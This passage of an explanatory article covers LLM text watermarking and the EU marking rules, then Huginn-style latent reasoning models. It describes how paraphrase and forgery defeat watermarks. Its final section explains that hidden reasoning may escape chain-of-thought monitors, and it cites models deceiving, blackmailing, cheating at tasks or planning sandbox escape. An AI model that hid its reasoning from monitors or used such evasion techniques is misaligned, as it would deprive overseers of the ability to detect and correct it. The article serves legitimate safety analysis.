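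| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72.9% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 99.4% | 2.6 times |
| 5 | 100% | 38 times |

The detector flagged no human text in these runs. The last column is a worst case, and the team later described the actual loss of quality at δ = 2 as marginal. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) derived an approximation for the share of green tokens that closely matched the observed rates in several models. Developers can use such a formula to calculate the bonus they need instead of finding it by trial and error.

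### What editing does

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) tested the watermark on text that someone had changed after the model wrote it. Much of the study reports results as AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random watermarked text higher than a random human one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On unedited text of at least 200 tokens, the AUC was above 0.999.

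The team first had two other language models rewrite the text: GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing. For texts of about 200 tokens, rewriting cut the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15. With 600 tokens, the AUC stayed above 0.9, even though GPT-3.5 tended to summarise, often halving the length.

People were better at removing the watermark. The team gave watermarked answers to 14 graduate students with writing experience and asked them to remove it while keeping the meaning and length, offering $100 gift certificates for the best rewrites. The detector still found the watermark in their versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

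The watermark survives because nobody rewrites everything. Names, technical terms and stock phrases tend to stay, and each one brings some of its original green tokens with it. If every token is a fraction ε more likely to be green than chance, the detector needs about

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

tokens to reach a given z. In the earlier example, 35 per cent green instead of 25 means that ε is 0.4, so 300 tokens are enough for z = 4. If a more thorough rewrite cuts ε to 0.1, the detector needs 4,800.

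The 800-token result is impressive, but 800 tokens is around 600 words, longer than most emails, product reviews and social media posts. The figure is also an average, so some writers evaded detection for longer. The paraphrasing models are now old, and a current one could probably restate an argument with fewer of the original phrases.

Pasting a watermarked passage into a long human-written document dilutes the signal. In the study, AUC ranged from below 0.85 to above 0.95 for a 600-token document with a quarter of its text watermarked. The team therefore added a detector that looks for the stretch of text with the highest z. If 150 of 600 tokens are watermarked and 60 per cent of those are green, the whole document has a z of about 5, while the pasted passage alone has nearly 10. Because this detector tries many stretches, it also finds more chance patterns in human text and needs a higher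 threshold.

The team compared the watermark with a method that checks a suspicious text against a database of everything the model has written. The database did as well or better on paraphrased text, while the watermark did better on passages pasted into other text. But the database requires the company to store all its users' output, which greatly reduces their privacy. DetectGPT, a detector that needs no help from the developer, did much worse on the altered texts.

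### Paraphrase, impossibility and forgery

Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that "sufficiently motivated attackers" can remove the watermark. But they argue that machine text used to be undetectable by default, whereas with a watermark someone has to make an effort to hide it. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka adds that this effort may make the text worse, because a person who doesn't know where the watermark is has to change words throughout the text. That makes a watermark useful for catching people who copy a chatbot's answer without thinking about detection, which must be most people, but of little use against an organised disinformation campaign.

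One theoretical objection is that as models get better at imitating people, their text will become statistically the same as human text, leaving nothing to detect. Kirchenbauer's team cites Chakraborty and colleagues, who argue that as long as some difference remains, detection is possible with enough text. A watermark creates such a difference on purpose, so the objection is much weaker against watermarks than against detectors that rely on style.

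"Watermarks in the Sand" makes the stronger argument that an attacker who can make small random changes to a text, and can tell whether it is still good, can continue until the text is effectively a fresh sample with no trace of the original pattern. A longer text doesn't help the detector against this attack. The practical objection is that the attacker needs many rewrites and a reliable judge of quality. Someone with a good enough model of their own might find it easier to have that model write the text in the first place.

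Forgery is more worrying for the person accused, because someone who works out the green lists could write a text that tests as machine-made and attribute it to somebody else. When the lists depend only on the preceding token, an outsider can partly reconstruct them by collecting a lot of output and counting which words follow which. The usual defence is to add a secret key to the hash and make the lists depend on several earlier tokens. In the simple version, using several tokens makes the watermark more fragile, since changing one token changes the lists for several that follow. Kirchenbauer and colleagues get around this with a rule that uses the candidate token and just one earlier token, which the key selects.

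If the key is secret, outsiders can't run the test themselves and have to trust whoever holds it. Secrecy also can't prevent cruder forgery. A watermark that survives editing will survive the addition of the word "not", so someone can reverse the meaning of a model's text and it will still test as the model's own.

Even without forgery, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would wrongly flag ten of every million human texts. The team considers this especially serious in schools, where an accusation can do great harm and catching a student does little for anyone's learning. Detectors that judge style can wrongly flag people writing in a second language. The watermark has an advantage here because its green lists don't depend on how well someone writes English.

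### Images, and text without a watermark

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), another paper Geiping worked on, applies a similar idea to images. A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture step by step. The developer adds a pattern of rings to the centre of the starting noise's Fourier transform, which represents the noise as a sum of waves. To test a picture, the developer runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the rings. The method requires no retraining, and in the original tests it withstood crops, flips and rotations far better than earlier methods. Rings suit rotation because they look the same from every angle. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reproduced the original results on unedited images but not on rotated ones, where the AUC was 0.463, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.935 in the original. *Hidden in the Noise*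 (2024) adds that the method can tell only a small number of keys apart, and that someone who compares many marked and unmarked images can estimate the pattern and forge it.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), also co-written by Geiping, presents a detector for machine text that has no watermark. Binoculars starts with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, which Jain's team used to filter out jailbreaks. Machine text usually has low perplexity, but a strange prompt can produce a strange text, which then looks human. Binoculars therefore divides the log perplexity by the log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a second, similar model. A low ratio suggests a machine. The detector caught over 90 per cent of ChatGPT samples at a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, without training on any ChatGPT text, and beat every open-source detector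 in the comparison. That result applies to the chatbots of 2023. Binoculars relies on machine text being unusually predictable to its two models, and text from newer models with different training may not be. A watermark is safer in this respect because the developer adds the signal deliberately.

### Watermarks in use

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 with its own SynthID-Text method, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude now uses a version of the same method. SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. As with the green lists, a key and the preceding few words determine the pattern, but no words get a bonus. A model normally uses a random number to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". SynthID-Text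 replaces that number with one computed from the key and the preceding words, and the detector checks whether the word choices fit the computed numbers.

The difference matters for quality. Suppose a word has a 10 per cent chance of being chosen and its only alternative has 90 per cent. With green lists, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the word's average chance over all possible splits rises to about 15 per cent, because the bonus helps unlikely words more than likely ones. A method that only replaces the source of randomness leaves the average at 10 per cent. Google used such a method to watermark part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings.

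Critics nevertheless complained in August 2026 that influencing word choice must make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had agreed with major providers on a threshold of 200 tokens (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The critics are wrong about the averages for Claude's type of watermark, but they have a point about the green lists.

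Press officers worried that a press release written by a person might carry an AI signature if Claude merely cleaned it up or translated it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Light proofreading is unlikely to leave a signature, since only Claude's few corrections can carry the pattern. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, and Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark. A positive test therefore shows that Claude probably handled the text, but not who had the ideas.

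By December 2026 the watermark covered all of Anthropic's current models and many older ones, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On some older models it may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. The detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and similar groups, and some companies, so an ordinary reader still can't check a text.

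### The EU's marking duty and open-weight models

Companies are watermarking now mainly because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way as artificially generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. That extension has now expired, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky noted on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Providers don't have to retroactively mark output generated before August, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

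A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires those who use the systems to label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Special provisions apply to text that a human has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

The law doesn't prescribe a particular watermark, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out a voluntary way to comply. Its methods include signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and the law firm PLMJ notes that logging a model's output is not enough by itself. No widely accepted benchmarks exist yet for how well a watermark has to work, so providers will at first test their own watermarks, according to Tech Policy Press. Given the reliability study, an obvious benchmark would be how many tokens a detector needs after a typical edit, at a fixed false positive rate.

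Open-weight models are the biggest gap. Ordinary software around the model applies both the green-list bonus and SynthID-Text's keyed choice after the model has computed its scores. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave that software out without any regulator noticing. The first draft of the code, as summarised in Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), suggested that developers train a mark into the weights. That would be harder to remove, but Souly and colleagues found that further training slowly weakened a backdoor, and a trained-in watermark might fade in the same way.

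The 2023 watermark paper assumed that any model an attacker could run freely would be much weaker than the watermarked one. If Geiping is right that open-weight models are only four to six months behind, that assumption no longer holds for most everyday writing. The law can still require the developers of these models to offer a marked version. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The European Commission's list of signatories includes the providers Meta and Mistral, which have both released open-weight models, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

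## What changes when a model reasons internally instead of in text?

Watermark detectors and chain-of-thought monitors both work on the text a model produces. In February 2025, Geiping and eight co-authors released Huginn-3.5B, a language model that can do more of its computation before it produces text. An ordinary model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it usually has to write more text to use more computation on a hard question. Huginn can run some of its layers again instead.

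### One block, many times

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide the model into three parts. To predict a token, it goes through these steps:

1. Two opening layers turn the text into an embedding e, a list of numbers for each token.
2. The program fills a second list of numbers, the state s₀, with random values.
3. Four core layers combine e with the state to make a new state. They do this r times: s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}).
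4. Two closing layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

An old method for finding square roots has the same structure. To find the root of 9, you start with any positive guess s and repeatedly replace it with (s + 9/s)/2. From 1, the guesses run 5, 3.4, 3.02, 3.0001. From 20, they take slightly longer to approach 3. The rule needs the 9 at every step to correct the guess. Huginn's core receives e at every step for the same reason. If it received the text only at the start, the result of a long run would depend on where the run began. The random start teaches the model not to rely on any particular first guess, and the team confirmed that different starts lead to similar paths.

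The number of layers a token passes through is

depth = 2 + 4r + 2

This gives 8 layers when r is 1, 132 when r is 32 and 260 when r is 64. The number of weights stays at 3.5 billion, of which about 1.5 billion are in the core.

During training, the program draws r at random, with an average of about 32. Most draws are lower, and a few are much higher. This trains the model to give a sensible prediction wherever it stops, whereas a model trained only at 32 repeats might be useless at 10 or 60. Computing a gradient through a repeat requires storing that repeat's intermediate numbers, so long runs could take too much memory. Training therefore computes the gradient through only the last eight repeats, which keeps memory use from depending on r. The opening layers still learn from every example because e enters each of those eight repeats.

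The first two attempts at full-scale training failed. In one, the model ended up with the same internal state for every token in a text. In the other, it learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 repeats gave no better predictions than one. The third run used different normalisation between layers and a lower learning rate. It processed about 800 billion tokens of text, heavy on mathematics and code, on the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee. The team could do only one such run and could not test other mixtures of data.

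### What the repeats add

The team also trained a second model with the same layers and data, but it runs the core only once. Its training stopped at 180 billion tokens, so the fair comparison is with Huginn at that stage. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems, here answered with written steps and marked leniently. The other tests are multiple choice, and guessing would score about 25. All figures are percentages.

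| Test | Twin, 180 billion tokens | Huginn, 180 billion, r = 32 | Huginn, 800 billion, r = 1 | Huginn, 800 billion, r = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 2.2 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 27.0 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 37.3 | 48.8 | 29.3 | 65.2 |
| SciQ (science facts) | 73.2 | 80.6 | 47.1 | 93.5 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 24.2 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 31.4 |

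With a single repeat of its core, Huginn hardly improved between 180 and 800 billion training tokens, so nearly everything it learned in that time depends on further repeats.

Gains from extra repeats level off at different points on different tasks. The HellaSwag score is close to its best after about 8 repeats, while scores on word problems and programming keep improving for longer. On ARC-Challenge, the score levels off at 8 to 12 repeats with no worked examples in the prompt, about 20 with one, and 32 with 25 or more. This fits the idea that the repeats extract information from the prompt. They help less with facts the model never stored. When the team supplied a relevant fact before each question in a science quiz, Huginn's score rose by 11 points, compared with 7 for OLMo-2, a stronger open model with 7 billion weights.

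Huginn beats the older Pythia models and is roughly level with the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo on general tests. It is far ahead of both on math word problems. But OLMo-2 does better than Huginn, scoring 66 per cent on GSM8K and 61 per cent on MMLU.

Comparing these models by size is misleading, since running one layer 32 times takes about as much compute as running 32 layers. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that Huginn should be compared with an ordinary model with 112 billion weights, which is 3.5 billion times 32. They are right in principle, but the number is too high because only the 1.5 billion core weights repeat. That gives 48 billion plus the layers that run once, close to the Huginn team's own figure of 50 billion for using the model. Training takes even less compute because of the shortened gradient, and the team compares it to training a 32-billion-weight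 model.

Multiplying a model's weights by its training tokens gives a rough measure of training compute. For Huginn that is 32 billion × 0.8 trillion, or 25.6 billion trillion. For OLMo-2 it is 7 billion × 4 trillion, or 28 billion trillion. OLMo-2, an ordinary model, did much better than Huginn with about the same compute by this estimate, although its developers had also chosen their data more carefully. The experiment shows that repeats help Huginn a great deal, but not that they are a better use of training compute than more text or more weights.

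### When to stop

The model can use fewer than 32 repeats on easy tokens. Geiping's team had it stop repeating once its predicted probabilities barely changed from one repeat to the next. Under this rule, it used about 3.5 more repeats on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. Its score on a conversation test fell only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56 out of 10. The method required no extra training, whereas ordinary models usually need some before they can stop early.

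A model can still be undecided when its prediction stops changing, though. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found that stopping at that point was often too soon for small recurrent models that had to combine several facts. They got better results by also requiring the prediction to be confident.

A model can also stop too late. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) looked at multiple-choice questions where Huginn had already settled on its final answer but the scores kept moving. Often the scores for all the options were rising together, or the leader was pulling further ahead, and neither changes the answer. A rule that waits for the scores to stop changing wastes those repeats. Luo and Yu analyzed completed runs, so they can explain the waste but don't yet have a rule for avoiding it.

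Repeats also take time and memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that a standard implementation stores a separate set of intermediate results for every repeat, so that later tokens can refer to them. Huginn can overwrite old sets, and in the conversation test it did no worse when it kept only four sets. It can also draft several tokens with few repeats and check them with many, which saves time because the check can reuse work from the draft.

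### Is this reasoning?

Geiping and colleagues plotted how the state of individual tokens moves from repeat to repeat. Many states settle at a point. Others orbit, such as the state for the "3" in a word problem about a 3-egg omelette. Some drift steadily in one direction, which the team suggests the model could use to count repeats. In a question about whether something is wrong, the state for the word "wrong" took especially long to settle. These are a few selected examples, and the shape of a path doesn't show what the model is computing. The orbits may be related to arithmetic, since other researchers have found periodic patterns in small models trained on it, but they could have another cause.

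Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for hidden steps more directly. They gave Huginn sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to reply with only the answer. If it worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should become a likely token first and the answer, 7, later. For 67 questions that Huginn got right, they translated its internal state into tokens after each repeat. Both numbers became likely within the first few repeats, and the final answer generally ranked higher from the start. The translation was unreliable, though. When two methods were applied to the same state after the fourth core layer, one produced words like "unity" and "friendships" and the other produced digits.

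Their results on GSM8K are more damaging. Without written steps, Huginn solved 3.1 per cent of the problems with 4 repeats, 4.9 per cent with 32, and no more with 256. With written steps, it solved between 25 and 38 per cent, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. But with written steps and only a single repeat, it solved none, as the table above shows. Huginn therefore needs both written steps and repeats to succeed at arithmetic, and the repeats seem mainly to make each written step more accurate.

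BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour student project, gives a small-scale example of this. When Huginn was asked for 732 + 359, its top choice for the third digit was 0 until the 22nd repeat and then switched to 9, which is correct. It was improving a guess and showed no sign of working through a sequence of intermediate results.

But recurrent models can learn to chain facts internally. Kohli's team trained small ones from scratch on invented facts and asked questions like "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" An ordinary model looks up the performer in its early layers and must then look up the spouse in a later one. If it stored the fact about the spouse only in the early layers, the second lookup fails. A recurrent model runs the same layers again, so it can find the fact there. On test questions that combined facts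 that had never been part of a combination in training, an ordinary model of equal depth failed completely, while a four-layer block run twice learned to answer them.

More repeats also made it possible to follow longer chains of facts. A model trained with 8 repeats on chains of up to 12 facts could follow 19 when given more repeats at test time. Beyond a certain number of repeats, the answers got worse. Re-entering the input at each step, as Huginn does, didn't prevent this.

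In the model trained on two-fact questions, Kohli's team could read the intermediate name, such as the performer, from the state. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a copy of their model on longer chains. It answered nearly every question with up to ten links, but no intermediate name became readable. A model can therefore follow a chain even when the links can't be read from its state as words, so Lu's failure to find readable steps in Huginn is weak evidence that Huginn doesn't reason in steps. The low GSM8K scores are better evidence, because a model with capable hidden reasoning should get more answers right.

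Other experiments use the Coconut design, which feeds the model's final internal numbers at one position back in as the next input, in place of a written token. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested Coconut and a related method, CODI. On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the hidden steps. On arithmetic the steps mattered, and the researchers could find a complete expected solution in them for 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers, if numbers from the question could count as part of it. When they looked for solutions taken from other problems, they found them only 2 to 8 per cent of the time. Finding a solution in the numbers doesn't prove that the model used it. These models had also learned from written solutions, so their hidden steps may have kept the form of that text. Huginn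 had no such training for its repeats, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their methods may not work on models that learn latent reasoning from the beginning.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, come closest to showing a hidden algorithm at work. They trained tiny Coconut-style models on longer puzzles made of statements like "A is B", without showing them solutions. After training on chains of 3 to 6 links, these models did best on chains of 7 to 12. A model trained to write out its steps did worst, because it had learned to choose its first step by superficial features of the puzzle.

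To test what the hidden steps did, Cheng and Zhang made a second version of each puzzle, swapping two connections so that the answer changed. Then they copied a hidden state from one run into the other. If the swap was near the beginning of the chain, copying an early state was enough to change the answer. If it was further along, only later states worked. One would expect this from a search moving outward from the starting point. The pattern was clear only in a version of the model that had to answer from its hidden states alone, without access to the puzzle. The model had four layers, so the result shows that training can produce such an algorithm, but not whether it did so in Huginn.

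### Fewer repeats, bigger models

Later work has tried to avoid the cost of training a recurrent model from scratch. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), McLeish and colleagues convert ordinary pretrained models into recurrent ones, gradually increasing the number of repeats during further training. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes the difficulty as preserving what the model can already do. Its middle layers have only received input from the layers before them, and now they have to accept their own output.

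New recurrent models tend to repeat less. The Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, use four repeats. Gao's team built Loopie, which has 20 billion weights, about 2 billion of them active for any one token, and runs each layer twice before going on to the next. It beat an ordinary 30-billion-weight model that took about as long to train. Loopie does roughly 40 per cent more arithmetic per token, but makes up the time because storing fewer layers lets the hardware work more efficiently. Despite the extra arithmetic, this result is the best answer so far to the objection that the same money would buy a better ordinary model, and it came from cutting the number of repeats from Huginn's 32 to two.

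### Can anyone monitor it?

Latent reasoning raises a safety concern because the monitors that Geiping named among companies' protections can read a written chain of thought but not a list of numbers. The Huginn paper presents it as an advantage that latent reasoning may capture thinking that is hard to put into words, but such thinking is also hard to monitor.

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues called the readability of models' reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. It is fragile because nothing forces models to keep reasoning in text. Hidden reasoning could be cheaper, which would give a company that cared mainly about cost a reason to switch. According to BlueDot Impact's project, researchers learned much of what they know about deception and blackmail in test scenarios by reading models' reasoning. Written reasoning isn't always an accurate record of how a model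 reached its answer, and ordinary models can already combine two or three facts without writing anything. But as Dilgren and Wiegreffe note, even imperfect reasoning text has helped people catch models cheating at their tasks.

One reasonable defence of Huginn's design is that it still writes tokens, repeating layers between them, whereas a Coconut-style model replaces the written reasoning itself. By default, Huginn also starts each new token from a fresh random state, so a long plan would have to be carried in the text or in the stored results that later tokens refer back to, much as in an ordinary model. It also needs written steps for difficult arithmetic. At two or four repeats, a recurrent model is comparable to an ordinary model with more layers, and nobody proposes banning those because they are hard to monitor.

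That defence applies to Huginn as it is, but the paper suggests changes that could weaken it. One is to start each token from the previous token's final state, which saves one or two repeats and lets hidden work carry over directly. Another, proposed for future research, is to train a model to move reasoning from written examples into the repeats. If that worked well, the written steps that Huginn now depends on would become unnecessary. A developer could keep both advantages by adding repeats and still requiring written reasoning, but would have to check that the text still contained the important steps.

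The team acknowledges in an appendix that reasoning internally makes oversight harder, but replies that people can analyse the paths of the model's states and interpret some of the mechanisms. So far this reply is weak, because an orbit in a plot doesn't show whether an agent is planning to break out of its sandbox, which a monitor needs to detect.

Geiping has also discussed the subject on podcasts. In March 2025, on TWIML AI's *Scaling Up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning with Jonas Geiping* (2025), he compared internal and written reasoning to human thought without and with words. The topics listed for that episode don't include safety. The Information Bottleneck's *Recurrent-Depth Models and Latent Reasoning with Jonas Geiping* (2025), from that November, has a chapter of about four minutes on safety and interpretability. Its published notes give the topic but not his answer.
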